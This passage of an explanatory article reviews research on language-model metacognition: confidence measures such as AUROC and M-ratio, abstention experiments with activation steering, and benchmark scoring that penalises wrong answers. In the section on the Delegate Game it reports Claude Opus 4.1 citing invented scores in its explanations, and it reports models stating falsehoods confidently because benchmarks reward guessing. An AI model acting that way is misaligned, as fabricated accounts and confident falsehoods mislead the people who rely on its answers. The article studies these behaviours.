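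AUROC and M-ratio can rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

Servajean and Servajean attribute the differences in AUROC between tasks to skill. AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine cases, but skill probably explains only part of the differences. GPT-5's meta-d′ was 2.77 for sentiment and 2.00 for speech or writing. Ideal observers with those values, rating on a continuous scale, would have AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.80, a drop of 0.08, whereas GPT-5's AUROC dropped by 0.15. Coarse ratings may explain much of the remaining drop, because the models used the full five-point scale only for sentiment.

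Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings when it looked for a missing "the". Its meta-d′ of 0.86 would give an AUROC of 0.64 on a continuous scale, but its actual AUROC was 0.55. Meta-d′ accounts for where the boundaries between ratings lie, so it can reflect information that a model's ratings express poorly. A user sees only the ratings, which at an AUROC of 0.55 are almost no help in finding mistakes, even though the M-ratio of 0.69 seems respectable.

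The M-ratio doesn't fully remove the influence of skill, either. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) examined 17 measures and found that many depended strongly on task performance. Most also gave unstable results when the same people were retested. According to Servajean and Servajean, Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default.

### When one mistake is costly

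In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean left out the confidence ratings and warned the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A cautious system should then require more evidence before giving that answer. In signal detection theory, this means shifting its criterion c.

GPT-5 did this on all three tasks. For sentiment, its criterion was 0.25 with no warning, 0.93 when the warning concerned the answer that requires evidence above the criterion, and −0.63 when it concerned the other answer. If d′ stayed at 3.24, the move from 0.25 to 0.93 lowered the false alarm rate for the risky answer from about 3% to 0.5%. It also raised the miss rate, the share of cases where this answer was correct but GPT-5 didn't give it, from about 9% to 24%.

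The theory also gives the best criterion for a known penalty. If both kinds of sentence are equally common, and wrongly giving the risky answer is k times as bad as the opposite mistake, the best criterion is

c = ln(k) / d′

GPT-5's criterion of 0.93 suits a penalty about 20 times as large, while DeepSeek's criterion of 0.31 under the same warning suits one about three times as large. Neither criterion is wrong, because the warning described the risk in words without giving a number (a later section covers prompts that state the penalty).

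DeepSeek and Mistral generally shifted less than GPT-5, and each showed no significant shift in one case. Some warnings also changed how well a model did the task. For example, GPT-5's d′ on the missing-word task differed by 41% between no warning and one of the warnings. Adjusting the criterion for these changes in d′ didn't alter the conclusions.

### Free-form answers

Most questions that people ask language models have more than two possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that meta-d′ is undefined for such questions. A model that names an author or a city isn't choosing between two categories, so there is no hit rate or false alarm rate from which to calculate d′.

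Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories and confidence as the evidence forces the M-ratio close to 1 for any system, because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of correctness against confidence. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper had this problem. The small remaining differences between models mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones.

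*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also restricts meta-d′ to two-choice tasks. It instead uses type-2 d′, the measure from the betting experiments, which works with any kind of question but doesn't correct for skill. Servajean and Servajean accept that researchers can apply meta-d′ to free-form answers by relabeling them as right or wrong, but warn that some of the method's assumptions may then fail.

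Cacioli's substitute comes from information theory. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measuring the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Cacioli divides it by the total uncertainty, the entropy of correctness:

normalised metacognitive information = (H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)) / H(correct)

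If a system is right with probability a, the entropy is

H(correct) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

In the gridworld section, decisions based on clear and faint cues were right 88% of the time overall, so the entropy of correctness was 0.529 bits. They were right 95% of the time for clear cues and 60% for faint ones, so knowing the type of cue lowers the average entropy to 0.423 bits. Confidence that distinguishes the two cues therefore removes 0.106 bits, or 20% of the uncertainty, while System A's constant confidence removes none.

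Normalised metacognitive information doesn't assume bell curves or require d′, but it doesn't correct for skill in the way the M-ratio does. Ideal observers with a d′ of 1, 2 and 3 all have an M-ratio of 1, yet they score 0.06, 0.19 and 0.32 on this measure. Dividing by the entropy adjusts for how often a system is right, but not for the quality of its evidence. Cacioli also reports that the measure ranked the models in the same order as the AUROC.

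### How a scoring error produced a headline result

Cacioli tested four open-weight models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The models answered every question at seven *temperatures* (settings that control how random a model's choice of words is), for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words and word fragments in the answer.

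The second version of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was on TriviaQA, the more informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1. Cacioli then checked the automatic scorer against 1,200 human judgements. The scorer accepted only answers that matched or closely resembled an entry on a list, so it often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence, such as "The capital is Canberra". Some models are much wordier than others, and the scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

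In the third version, from July 2026, the scorer also marks an answer correct if it contains one of the listed answers. The table shows the TriviaQA results before and after this correction.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Normalised information before | Normalised information after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
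| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

The correction raised accuracies by 2.7 to 13.3 points. Mistral gained the most and fell from first place to third in metacognitive information. The rank correlation with accuracy weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, chance alone gives a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

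Wrong labels can make confidence look more informative than it is. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes how this happens when both the scorer and the confidence depend on answer length. If the scorer wrongly rejects long answers and the model has low confidence in them, low confidence appears to predict wrong answers even though those answers are correct. Something like this probably happened with Mistral, whose AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792 after the labels were corrected.

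Multiple-choice questions can have the same problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a scorer took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer, so a model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong was marked wrong. On one test, this gave a terser model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points.

Cacioli's corrected figures still contain scoring errors. In a further check on seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the new scorer still rejected were correct, and this share varied between models by a factor of 2.4. The paper also says that Gemma-2 has the least informative confidence on both sets of questions, but its table gives Mistral a lower value on Natural Questions (0.085, against 0.108 for Gemma-2).

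### A perfect correlation across four models

Cacioli measured how much each model's accuracy improves when it answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident. Accuracy rose by 26.3 points for the base version of Llama-3, 24.4 for the instruct version and 17.4 for Gemma-2. After the correction, the four models ranked in the same order on this gain as on metacognitive information (a rank correlation of 1), which was a stronger match than before.

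Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated quantities would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly. These two aren't independent measurements, because Cacioli computed both from the same answers and confidences, and both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC ranks the models in the same order, so it predicts the improvement just as well.

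Less accurate models also have more room to improve. With a perfect ranking, the base version of Llama-3 would have gained 47.8 points and the instruct version 41.6. The base version achieved 55% of its possible gain and the instruct version 59%, so the instruct version did better by this measure, although the base version gained more points.

Within each of the four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. Gemma-2's metacognitive information was 0.079 on those questions and 0.275 on popular culture, so a confidence threshold that works well on one subject could let through many more mistakes on another. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, accuracy fell but metacognitive information stayed nearly constant in three of the models. In the fourth, the base version of Llama-3, confidence became substantially more informative.

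### The effect of the confidence scale

When a model states its confidence in words or numbers, the measured efficiency also depends on the scale in the prompt. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked seven models for confidence on scales from 0–5 to 0–100, using questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, the six main models gave mostly round numbers, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

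All seven models had their highest reported M-ratio on the 0–20 scale. The table gives three of them.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

A confidence scale from 60 to 100 made the results much worse, because the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading their replies over the new range. GPT-5.2's reported M-ratio on this scale was 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell well outside the range.

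But these aren't M-ratios in the usual sense. Dai and Wang compute d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of correctness against confidence, the procedure Cacioli rejects. The two values differ only in the threshold for "high" confidence. These ratios don't measure how much of its evidence a model uses, and they aren't comparable with Servajean and Servajean's.

The comparison between scales can still hold despite this objection. Each model's accuracy was about the same on every scale, so differences in skill can't explain the results. What Dai and Wang call meta-d′ is essentially type-2 d′, and it was also highest on the 0–20 scale for every model. But they counted confidence as high only when it was above a fixed threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 of the range. At 0.95, a reply of 19 out of 20 counts as low, while 96 out of 100 counts as high. Some of the advantage of the 0–20 scale may therefore come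 from where these thresholds fall among the numbers the models give most often. Dai and Wang suggest analysing all thresholds in future work.

### When a less accurate assistant helps more

A developer can use the M-ratio to check whether a model could make better use of its evidence when setting its confidence. *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, by Trinh, Pham and colleagues, uses meta-d′ itself to help a program learn which of several models to trust on a task. For a person taking advice from an AI, accuracy matters, and so does how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not a better AI could do more with the same evidence.

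Li and Steyvers worked out how these two properties combine. They assume that the person knows her own chance of being right, h, and knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. She follows the AI when its chance of being right is at least h, and otherwise keeps her own answer. If the AI's accuracy is θ, her final accuracy is

h × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (logit h − logit θ)/d − d/2

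Here d is the difference between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve into a proportion, and logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The first bracket is the share of questions on which she keeps her own answer. The last term covers the AI's right answers that she accepts.

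Suppose one assistant is right 75% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.70, while another is right 65% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.90.

| Person's accuracy alone | With the 75% assistant | With the 65% assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| 60% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 86.3% |

A person who is right 40% of the time should follow either assistant on most questions, so she does better with the more accurate one. A person who is right 80% of the time needs an assistant only for the questions she would get wrong. She does better with the less accurate assistant because she can more easily tell when its advice is better than her own judgement.

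In the coloured-dots experiment described earlier, users of the assistant that was right 55% of the time did significantly better in the end than users of three of the four assistants that were right 66% of the time.

Based on how well users of this less accurate assistant did alone, the formula predicts that they would reach 78% with its help, which matches the actual result. For users of the 66% assistant with the same AUROC of 0.99, it predicts 82%, but they also reached only 78%. Li and Steyvers expect people to fall short of their formula, because it describes someone who knows exactly how far to trust the AI at each level of confidence.

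## Testing whether a language model acts on its confidence

A person can use an AI system's confidence even if the system doesn't. For example, researchers might train a probe that detects most of a language model's mistakes from its internal activity, while the model still answers every question. Phua's gridworld agents bet according to their confidence because a fixed rule compared it with 0.5. A language model that can decline a question has no such rule built in, so researchers have to test whether confidence affects what it does.

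*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, describes a four-phase test of this kind.

| Phase | The model's task | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Choose one of four answers | Measure confidence before abstaining is possible |
| 2 | Choose one of four answers, or option 5 to abstain | See whether that confidence predicts abstention |
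| 3 | The same, while researchers alter the model's internal activity | Test for a causal effect |
| 4 | Answer only if confidence exceeds a stated threshold | See how the model applies a threshold |

The researchers turned 1,000 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset into multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, none of which is current. They dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

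The main measure of confidence is the probability a model gave to its chosen answer in phase 1, recalibrated by dividing the model's internal scores by a constant chosen on another 1,000 questions. Measuring confidence in phase 1 matters because option 5, abstaining, takes probability away from the four answers once it is available. A low probability for the best answer could then result from the decision to abstain rather than cause it.

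### Predicting when a model abstains

In phase 2, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and recommended option 5 when no answer was clearly correct. Every question did have a correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The table shows how well each of four predictors, used alone, forecasts its abstentions. A pseudo-R² of 0 means the predictor forecasts no better than the overall abstention rate, and 1 means it forecasts perfectly.

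| Predictor | Pseudo-R² |
| --- | --- |
| Calibrated confidence from phase 1 | 0.106 |
| Difficulty: GPT-4o's accuracy on the question over 20 runs with reordered options | 0.019 |
| Topic and phrasing, from sentence embeddings | 0.017 |
| Similarity of the question to text retrieved from Wikipedia | 0.005 |

Confidence is clearly the best of the four, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. With confidence c as the only predictor, the fitted formula is

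P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.75 − 4.87c))

The formula gives GPT-4o a 58% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.5 and a 16% chance at 0.9, with answering and abstaining equally likely at 0.56. After adding difficulty to the formula, the paper puts this point at 0.77, which is hard to reconcile with the small improvement that adding difficulty made to the forecast.

Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models. The models varied widely in how often they abstained, and abstaining improved their accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points.

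| Model | Accuracy in phase 1 | Abstentions in phase 2 | Accuracy when answering in phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

(The last column follows from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. The paper itself gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen.)

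The researchers also asked each model to rate its confidence in its phase 1 answer on a ten-step verbal scale. These ratings predicted correctness less well than the calibrated probabilities did, but including them improved predictions of when each of the four models would abstain. The ratings and probabilities had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers conclude that abstention depends on more than the strength of the leading answer.

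Phase 4 shows how closely the models follow an explicit threshold T. (The next section covers prompts that state a penalty instead.) Leaving out a small effect of difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

T = 1.80c − 97.6

with both T and c in percent. If it had followed the instruction exactly, this would have been T = c. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. The corresponding threshold was about 54% for Gemma and 76% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was close to the instruction on average but applied it loosely. With a threshold 20 points above its balance point, it still answered 38% of the time.

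Gemma mostly did not follow the instruction as originally worded, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show that it can use a threshold when given a suitable prompt, but not that it usually does.

### Steering the model towards abstention

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, so the researchers tested for a causal effect by altering Gemma's activity with *activation steering*. They recorded the activity at the end of the prompt for 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer over option 5, and for 25 on which the preference was weak. They then subtracted the weak-preference average from the strong-preference average to get a vector. Adding this vector to Gemma's activity on a new question should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

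Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The accuracy of the answers it gave changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The activity at this position clearly has a causal effect on abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone. The researchers selected the questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and option 5. The two groups of questions differed by 0.35 in the average probability of the best answer and by 0.15 in that of option 5. The vector may therefore partly encode a tendency to pick option 5. The researchers built the vector in the same setting in which they applied it, which is common practice, but a vector from phase 1, where option 5 didn't exist, would better separate confidence from this tendency.

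They also estimated that 67% of the effect passed through confidence and another 26% came from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But they measured the change in confidence as the change in the same gap. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than all four answers, that is, when the gap was negative. The 67% therefore relates abstention to a measure that nearly defines it.

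The effect of Phua's lesion followed from his network's wiring. Gemma has no separate confidence head, and its wiring doesn't determine in advance what steering will do. But steering adds a signal instead of removing one. It shows that changing this activity is enough to change abstention, but not that Gemma needs it to abstain sensibly.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Removing a signal, or replacing it with one from another question, can help locate where a model computes its confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did both in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Their prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and a request to rate the answer. It ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating.

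Gemma might evaluate the answer only at the final colon, or it might do so as soon as the answer ends and retrieve the result later. Each position in a language model can draw only on earlier text, so the activity at the line break after the answer can't depend on the request for a rating that follows. If changing that activity systematically changes the rating, the model must already have evaluated the answer there.

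| Intervention | At the line break | At the final colon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steer towards high or low confidence | Ratings shift, most at layers 21–25 | Ratings shift, most at layers 30–35 |
| Erase the answer, then restore the original activity at one position | Rating partly recovers, most at layer 25 | Rating almost fully recovers after layer 30 |
| Replace the activity with an average over many questions | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 |
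| Insert activity from a question with a different rating | Rating moves towards that question's rating, most at layer 26 | Same effect in later layers |

None of these interventions had an effect at the position just after the line break. The order of the layers fits the second account, in which the model evaluates the answer early and retrieves the result at the colon.

The last intervention resembles Phua's shuffling of summaries between trials, but Kumaran and colleagues added a control that his experiment lacked by also swapping activity between questions with similar ratings. These swaps caused much less change, so the effect doesn't come merely from inserting another question's activity.

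Kumaran and colleagues then stopped the model from passing information directly between certain positions in the text. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking the path from the line break to the colon changed up to 21% of the ratings. Blocking the path from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect. They suggest that the information in that case travels through the more than 100 words and symbols in between.

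Even the successful block left most ratings intact, and replacing activity with an average disrupted them only partly. Phua's confidence head had no other source of information, whereas a language model seems to have several. Information at one position may be important even if intervening there has a weak effect, because other routes may compensate.

Kumaran and colleagues found that steering, restoring or replacing activity just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that steering at the same position did affect abstention. The tasks may explain the difference. In the multiple-choice test, Gemma has already read all the options by that point, and its next output is either an answer or an abstention. In the trivia test, it hasn't yet produced an answer to evaluate. Abstention and stated confidence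 may also depend on different signals.

### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

If a model's decisions don't match its stated probability, they might reflect information that the probability leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for such cases in four medical tasks. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout a description of a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, the model could diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. The probability is about the patient, not the model's own answer, but it should guide the decision just as confidence in an answer would.

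Comparing a model's stated probability with the one its decision implies requires knowing how heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake. A model that assigns a disease a 30% probability and still diagnoses it may treat a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues therefore test two conditions that should hold regardless of those weights.

Once the stated probability is known, the model's decision should reveal nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. It diagnoses 40 of them, of whom 20 are ill, and rules the disease out for the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, yet the decisions separate patients with a 50% risk from patients with a 17% risk. Replacing the stated 30% with these two risks lowers the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.183,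 a 13% improvement.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed to meet this condition. GPT-5 counts as two models because the researchers ran it with high and with minimal reasoning. On average, adding the decision improved predictions by 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others, though the margin of error includes zero for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The improvement was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for children with fever, at 2%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the discrepancy.

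The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, decisions should shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. Nine combinations met it clearly and six were compatible with it. Only Llama on the fever task violated it.

The stated probabilities and the decisions mostly moved together, and the stronger models' decisions carried little information beyond the stated probabilities. Some of that extra information may come from imprecise reporting. If a model rounds both 27% and 33% to 30%, or gives slightly different numbers each time, its decisions can carry extra information even though the decisions and the stated probabilities come from the same estimate. Passing the tests also wouldn't prove that a stated probability causes the decisions, because the researchers didn't alter anything inside the models.

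### Answering or delegating

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models through their decisions rather than their stated confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on 50 questions, then decides whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below 60%. The game is much like Dienes and Seth's no-loss gamble, with a teammate in place of the card.

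Ackerman first tested seventeen models from 2024 and 2025, without a teammate, on science and general-knowledge questions in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The models then played the game with the same questions. He calculated the correlation between getting a question right in the first test and choosing to answer it in the game, controlling for visible features such as topic and length.

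Many models had a positive correlation, but the highest was 0.3. The correlation with the spread of a model's probabilities over the answer options was stronger, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose decisions made the team more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

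Poor use of confidence only partly explains these modest results. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, even to a strong teammate, which lowers the score of a model whose confidence is informative. The models also changed their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, so their confidence during the game may have differed from their confidence in the first test.

When the prompt allowed explanations, they weren't a reliable guide to the decisions. Claude Opus 4.1 received no score for its earlier answers, but it cited invented scores of 22% in one explanation and 64% in others.

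### Fluency and apparent difficulty

A model could pass many of these tests without monitoring itself. It might abstain when no answer is very probable, or when a question looks like one most people would get wrong.

Ackerman's results are strong evidence that apparent difficulty influences delegation. For some models, he asked what percentage of college-educated people would know each answer. Together with features such as the topic, this estimate often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own earlier performance did. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions.

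Ackerman replies that the model's choices in the game were still linked to its own uncertainty after he controlled for these features. Those choices also depended less on the features than the model's answers to direct questions about confidence did. But he could control only for the features he measured, and he acknowledges that there may be others.

The difficulty measure in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* records how often GPT-4o got a question right, so it doesn't fully account for how hard the question looks. A question about an obscure award can look hard and still be easy for the model. The embeddings capture some of this apparent difficulty, but the researchers kept only ten components, which contain 23% of the variation. Apparent difficulty could therefore also explain why stated confidence predicts abstention so well and correctness so poorly.

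Answer probability, or *fluency*, is harder to separate from confidence in that study because the main measure of confidence is itself an answer probability. When the model's probability is spread thinly over four answers, option 5 can be the most probable choice without a separate evaluation. The researchers accept that this could explain the link between calibrated confidence and abstention. Ackerman tested for a similar problem with a version of his game in which the model first outputs only its decision to answer or delegate, and sees the question again if it chose to answer. The effect weakened but generally remained.

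Kumaran and colleagues compared stated confidence with fluency directly. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activity at the line break explained 38%, so stated confidence isn't just a report of fluency. However, that activity consists of many numbers, which could also encode how hard the question looks. The additional information didn't make the ratings better at detecting errors. Their AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's words.

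Asking a model to check its answer sometimes adds useful information. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked small models whether their answers were correct, and compared the probability they gave to "True" with the average log-probability of the answer's words. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using the check instead of the average raised the AUROC on science questions from 0.56 to 0.89. On questions about common misconceptions, the AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.67, and for TinyLlama it fell from 0.56 to 0.36, worse than chance. The summed log-probability, which needs no second request to the model, was often better on those questions.

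A second model could help to test whether a model abstains because it monitors itself or because a question looks hard. Ackerman cites researchers who count something as introspection only if it uses information that a third party lacks. The second model would read the same questions and predict which ones the first model will get wrong. If those predictions matched the first model's errors as well as the first model's own abstentions did, the apparent difficulty of the questions could explain the abstentions without self-monitoring.

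## Telling a language model what a wrong answer costs

Most language model benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a mistake or "I don't know". A model that is only 5% sure of an answer gains 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it maximises its expected score by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods confidently. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, which favours guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

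OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, compares two of the company's models on questions from SimpleQA.

| Share of questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many mistakes. Subtracting just 0.05 points for each mistake would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, the scores per hundred questions would be −4 and −51, and both models would do worse than a program that always abstains.

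### Putting the penalty in the question

Some exams subtract points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in existing benchmarks and stating the rule in each question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

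This is the betting threshold from earlier, solved for the penalty, so a target of 0.75 means a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this target as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

When a question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a model that rarely abstains does best if the penalty is low, and one that often abstains does best if it is high. Stating the penalty makes it possible for a single model to do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains.

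A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It mainly describes the rule as a reward of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original rule, so the best decision is the same under both.

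The revised version also includes an experiment with four models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It tests a simple safeguard in which the model gives two answers, compares them and abstains if they are inconsistent. Each table cell gives the score without the safeguard and then with it. The net score is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
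| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would drop the safeguard, but the net score favors keeping it. The penalty has this effect on the net score even when the model isn't told about the penalty, as the middle column shows. Stating the rule improved the net scores of all four models when no safeguard was used.

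The models also abstained more as t rose, but not enough. Without a safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A benchmark that states one can't test whether a model works out for itself how much a mistake matters.

### What one net score hides

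Without a stated rule, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same net score, 0.05 and 0.07. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, and the models abstained on the remaining questions.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 49% | 37% |
| Wrong | 44% | 30% |
| Abstained | 7% | 33% |
| Right when answering | 53% | 55% |

GPT-5 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two differences almost cancel out. In general, if a is the accuracy when answering and L is the penalty,

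net score = coverage × [a − L(1 − a)]

With L = 1, a model can score 0.2 by answering all the questions with 60% accuracy, 40% of them with 75% accuracy, or 20% of them with 100% accuracy. A benchmark should therefore report the net score along with coverage and accuracy on the questions answered.

Even these two figures don't show how much a model knows. A model that answers 20% of the questions, all correctly, may know nothing else, or it may be withholding many right answers. Researchers can find out by asking for its best guess on every question it declined. The accuracy over all questions, including these guesses, measures knowledge separately from willingness to abstain. The guesses also show whether the model would have got the declined questions wrong.

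For example, if System B from the earlier sections uses a higher threshold with a penalty of 3, its net score rises from −0.2 to 0.4, although its ability to answer the questions is unchanged.

### Paying a model to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used forced guesses to test whether a prompt can make models abstain on the right questions. They told the models to give a confidence with each answer and stated payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. The prompt also included five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The researchers only stated the payoffs in the prompt and didn't use them for training.

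The main tests used PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The figures below are for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and are calculated from the rates the researchers report.

| Per 100 questions | Plain question | Full prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers given | 45 | 36 |
| Wrong answers given | 52 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 3 | 44 |
| Right answers, counting forced guesses | 46 | 45 |

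The model could answer about as many questions correctly with either prompt. With the full prompt, it withheld 35 answers that would have been wrong and 9 that would have been right.

The researchers then removed one part of the prompt at a time. They measured how well the model chose when to abstain as the share of would-be mistakes it withheld minus the share of would-be right answers it withheld. This difference, here called *targeting*, is 0 if abstention is unrelated to correctness and 1 if the model withholds all its mistakes and nothing else.

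| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among answers | Targeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |

Removing the payoffs removes both the penalty and the reward for abstaining, so to isolate the reward, Zong and colleagues compared a prompt that gave payoffs only for right and wrong answers with one that added the 0.4 points. Adding the reward improved targeting in all three models they compared on PopQA, but adding the principles made a larger difference for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Meta's Llama-3-8B.

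The full prompt's overall effect also varied by model. Compared with the plain question, it cut the error rate on answered questions from 53% to 36% for GPT-5 mini, from 44% to 32% for Gemini and from 68% to 52% for Llama. Coverage, the share of questions answered, fell to 56%, 71% and 45%, respectively. Simply allowing the models to say "I don't know" made coverage vary much more, from 0.2% for Llama to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Gemini.

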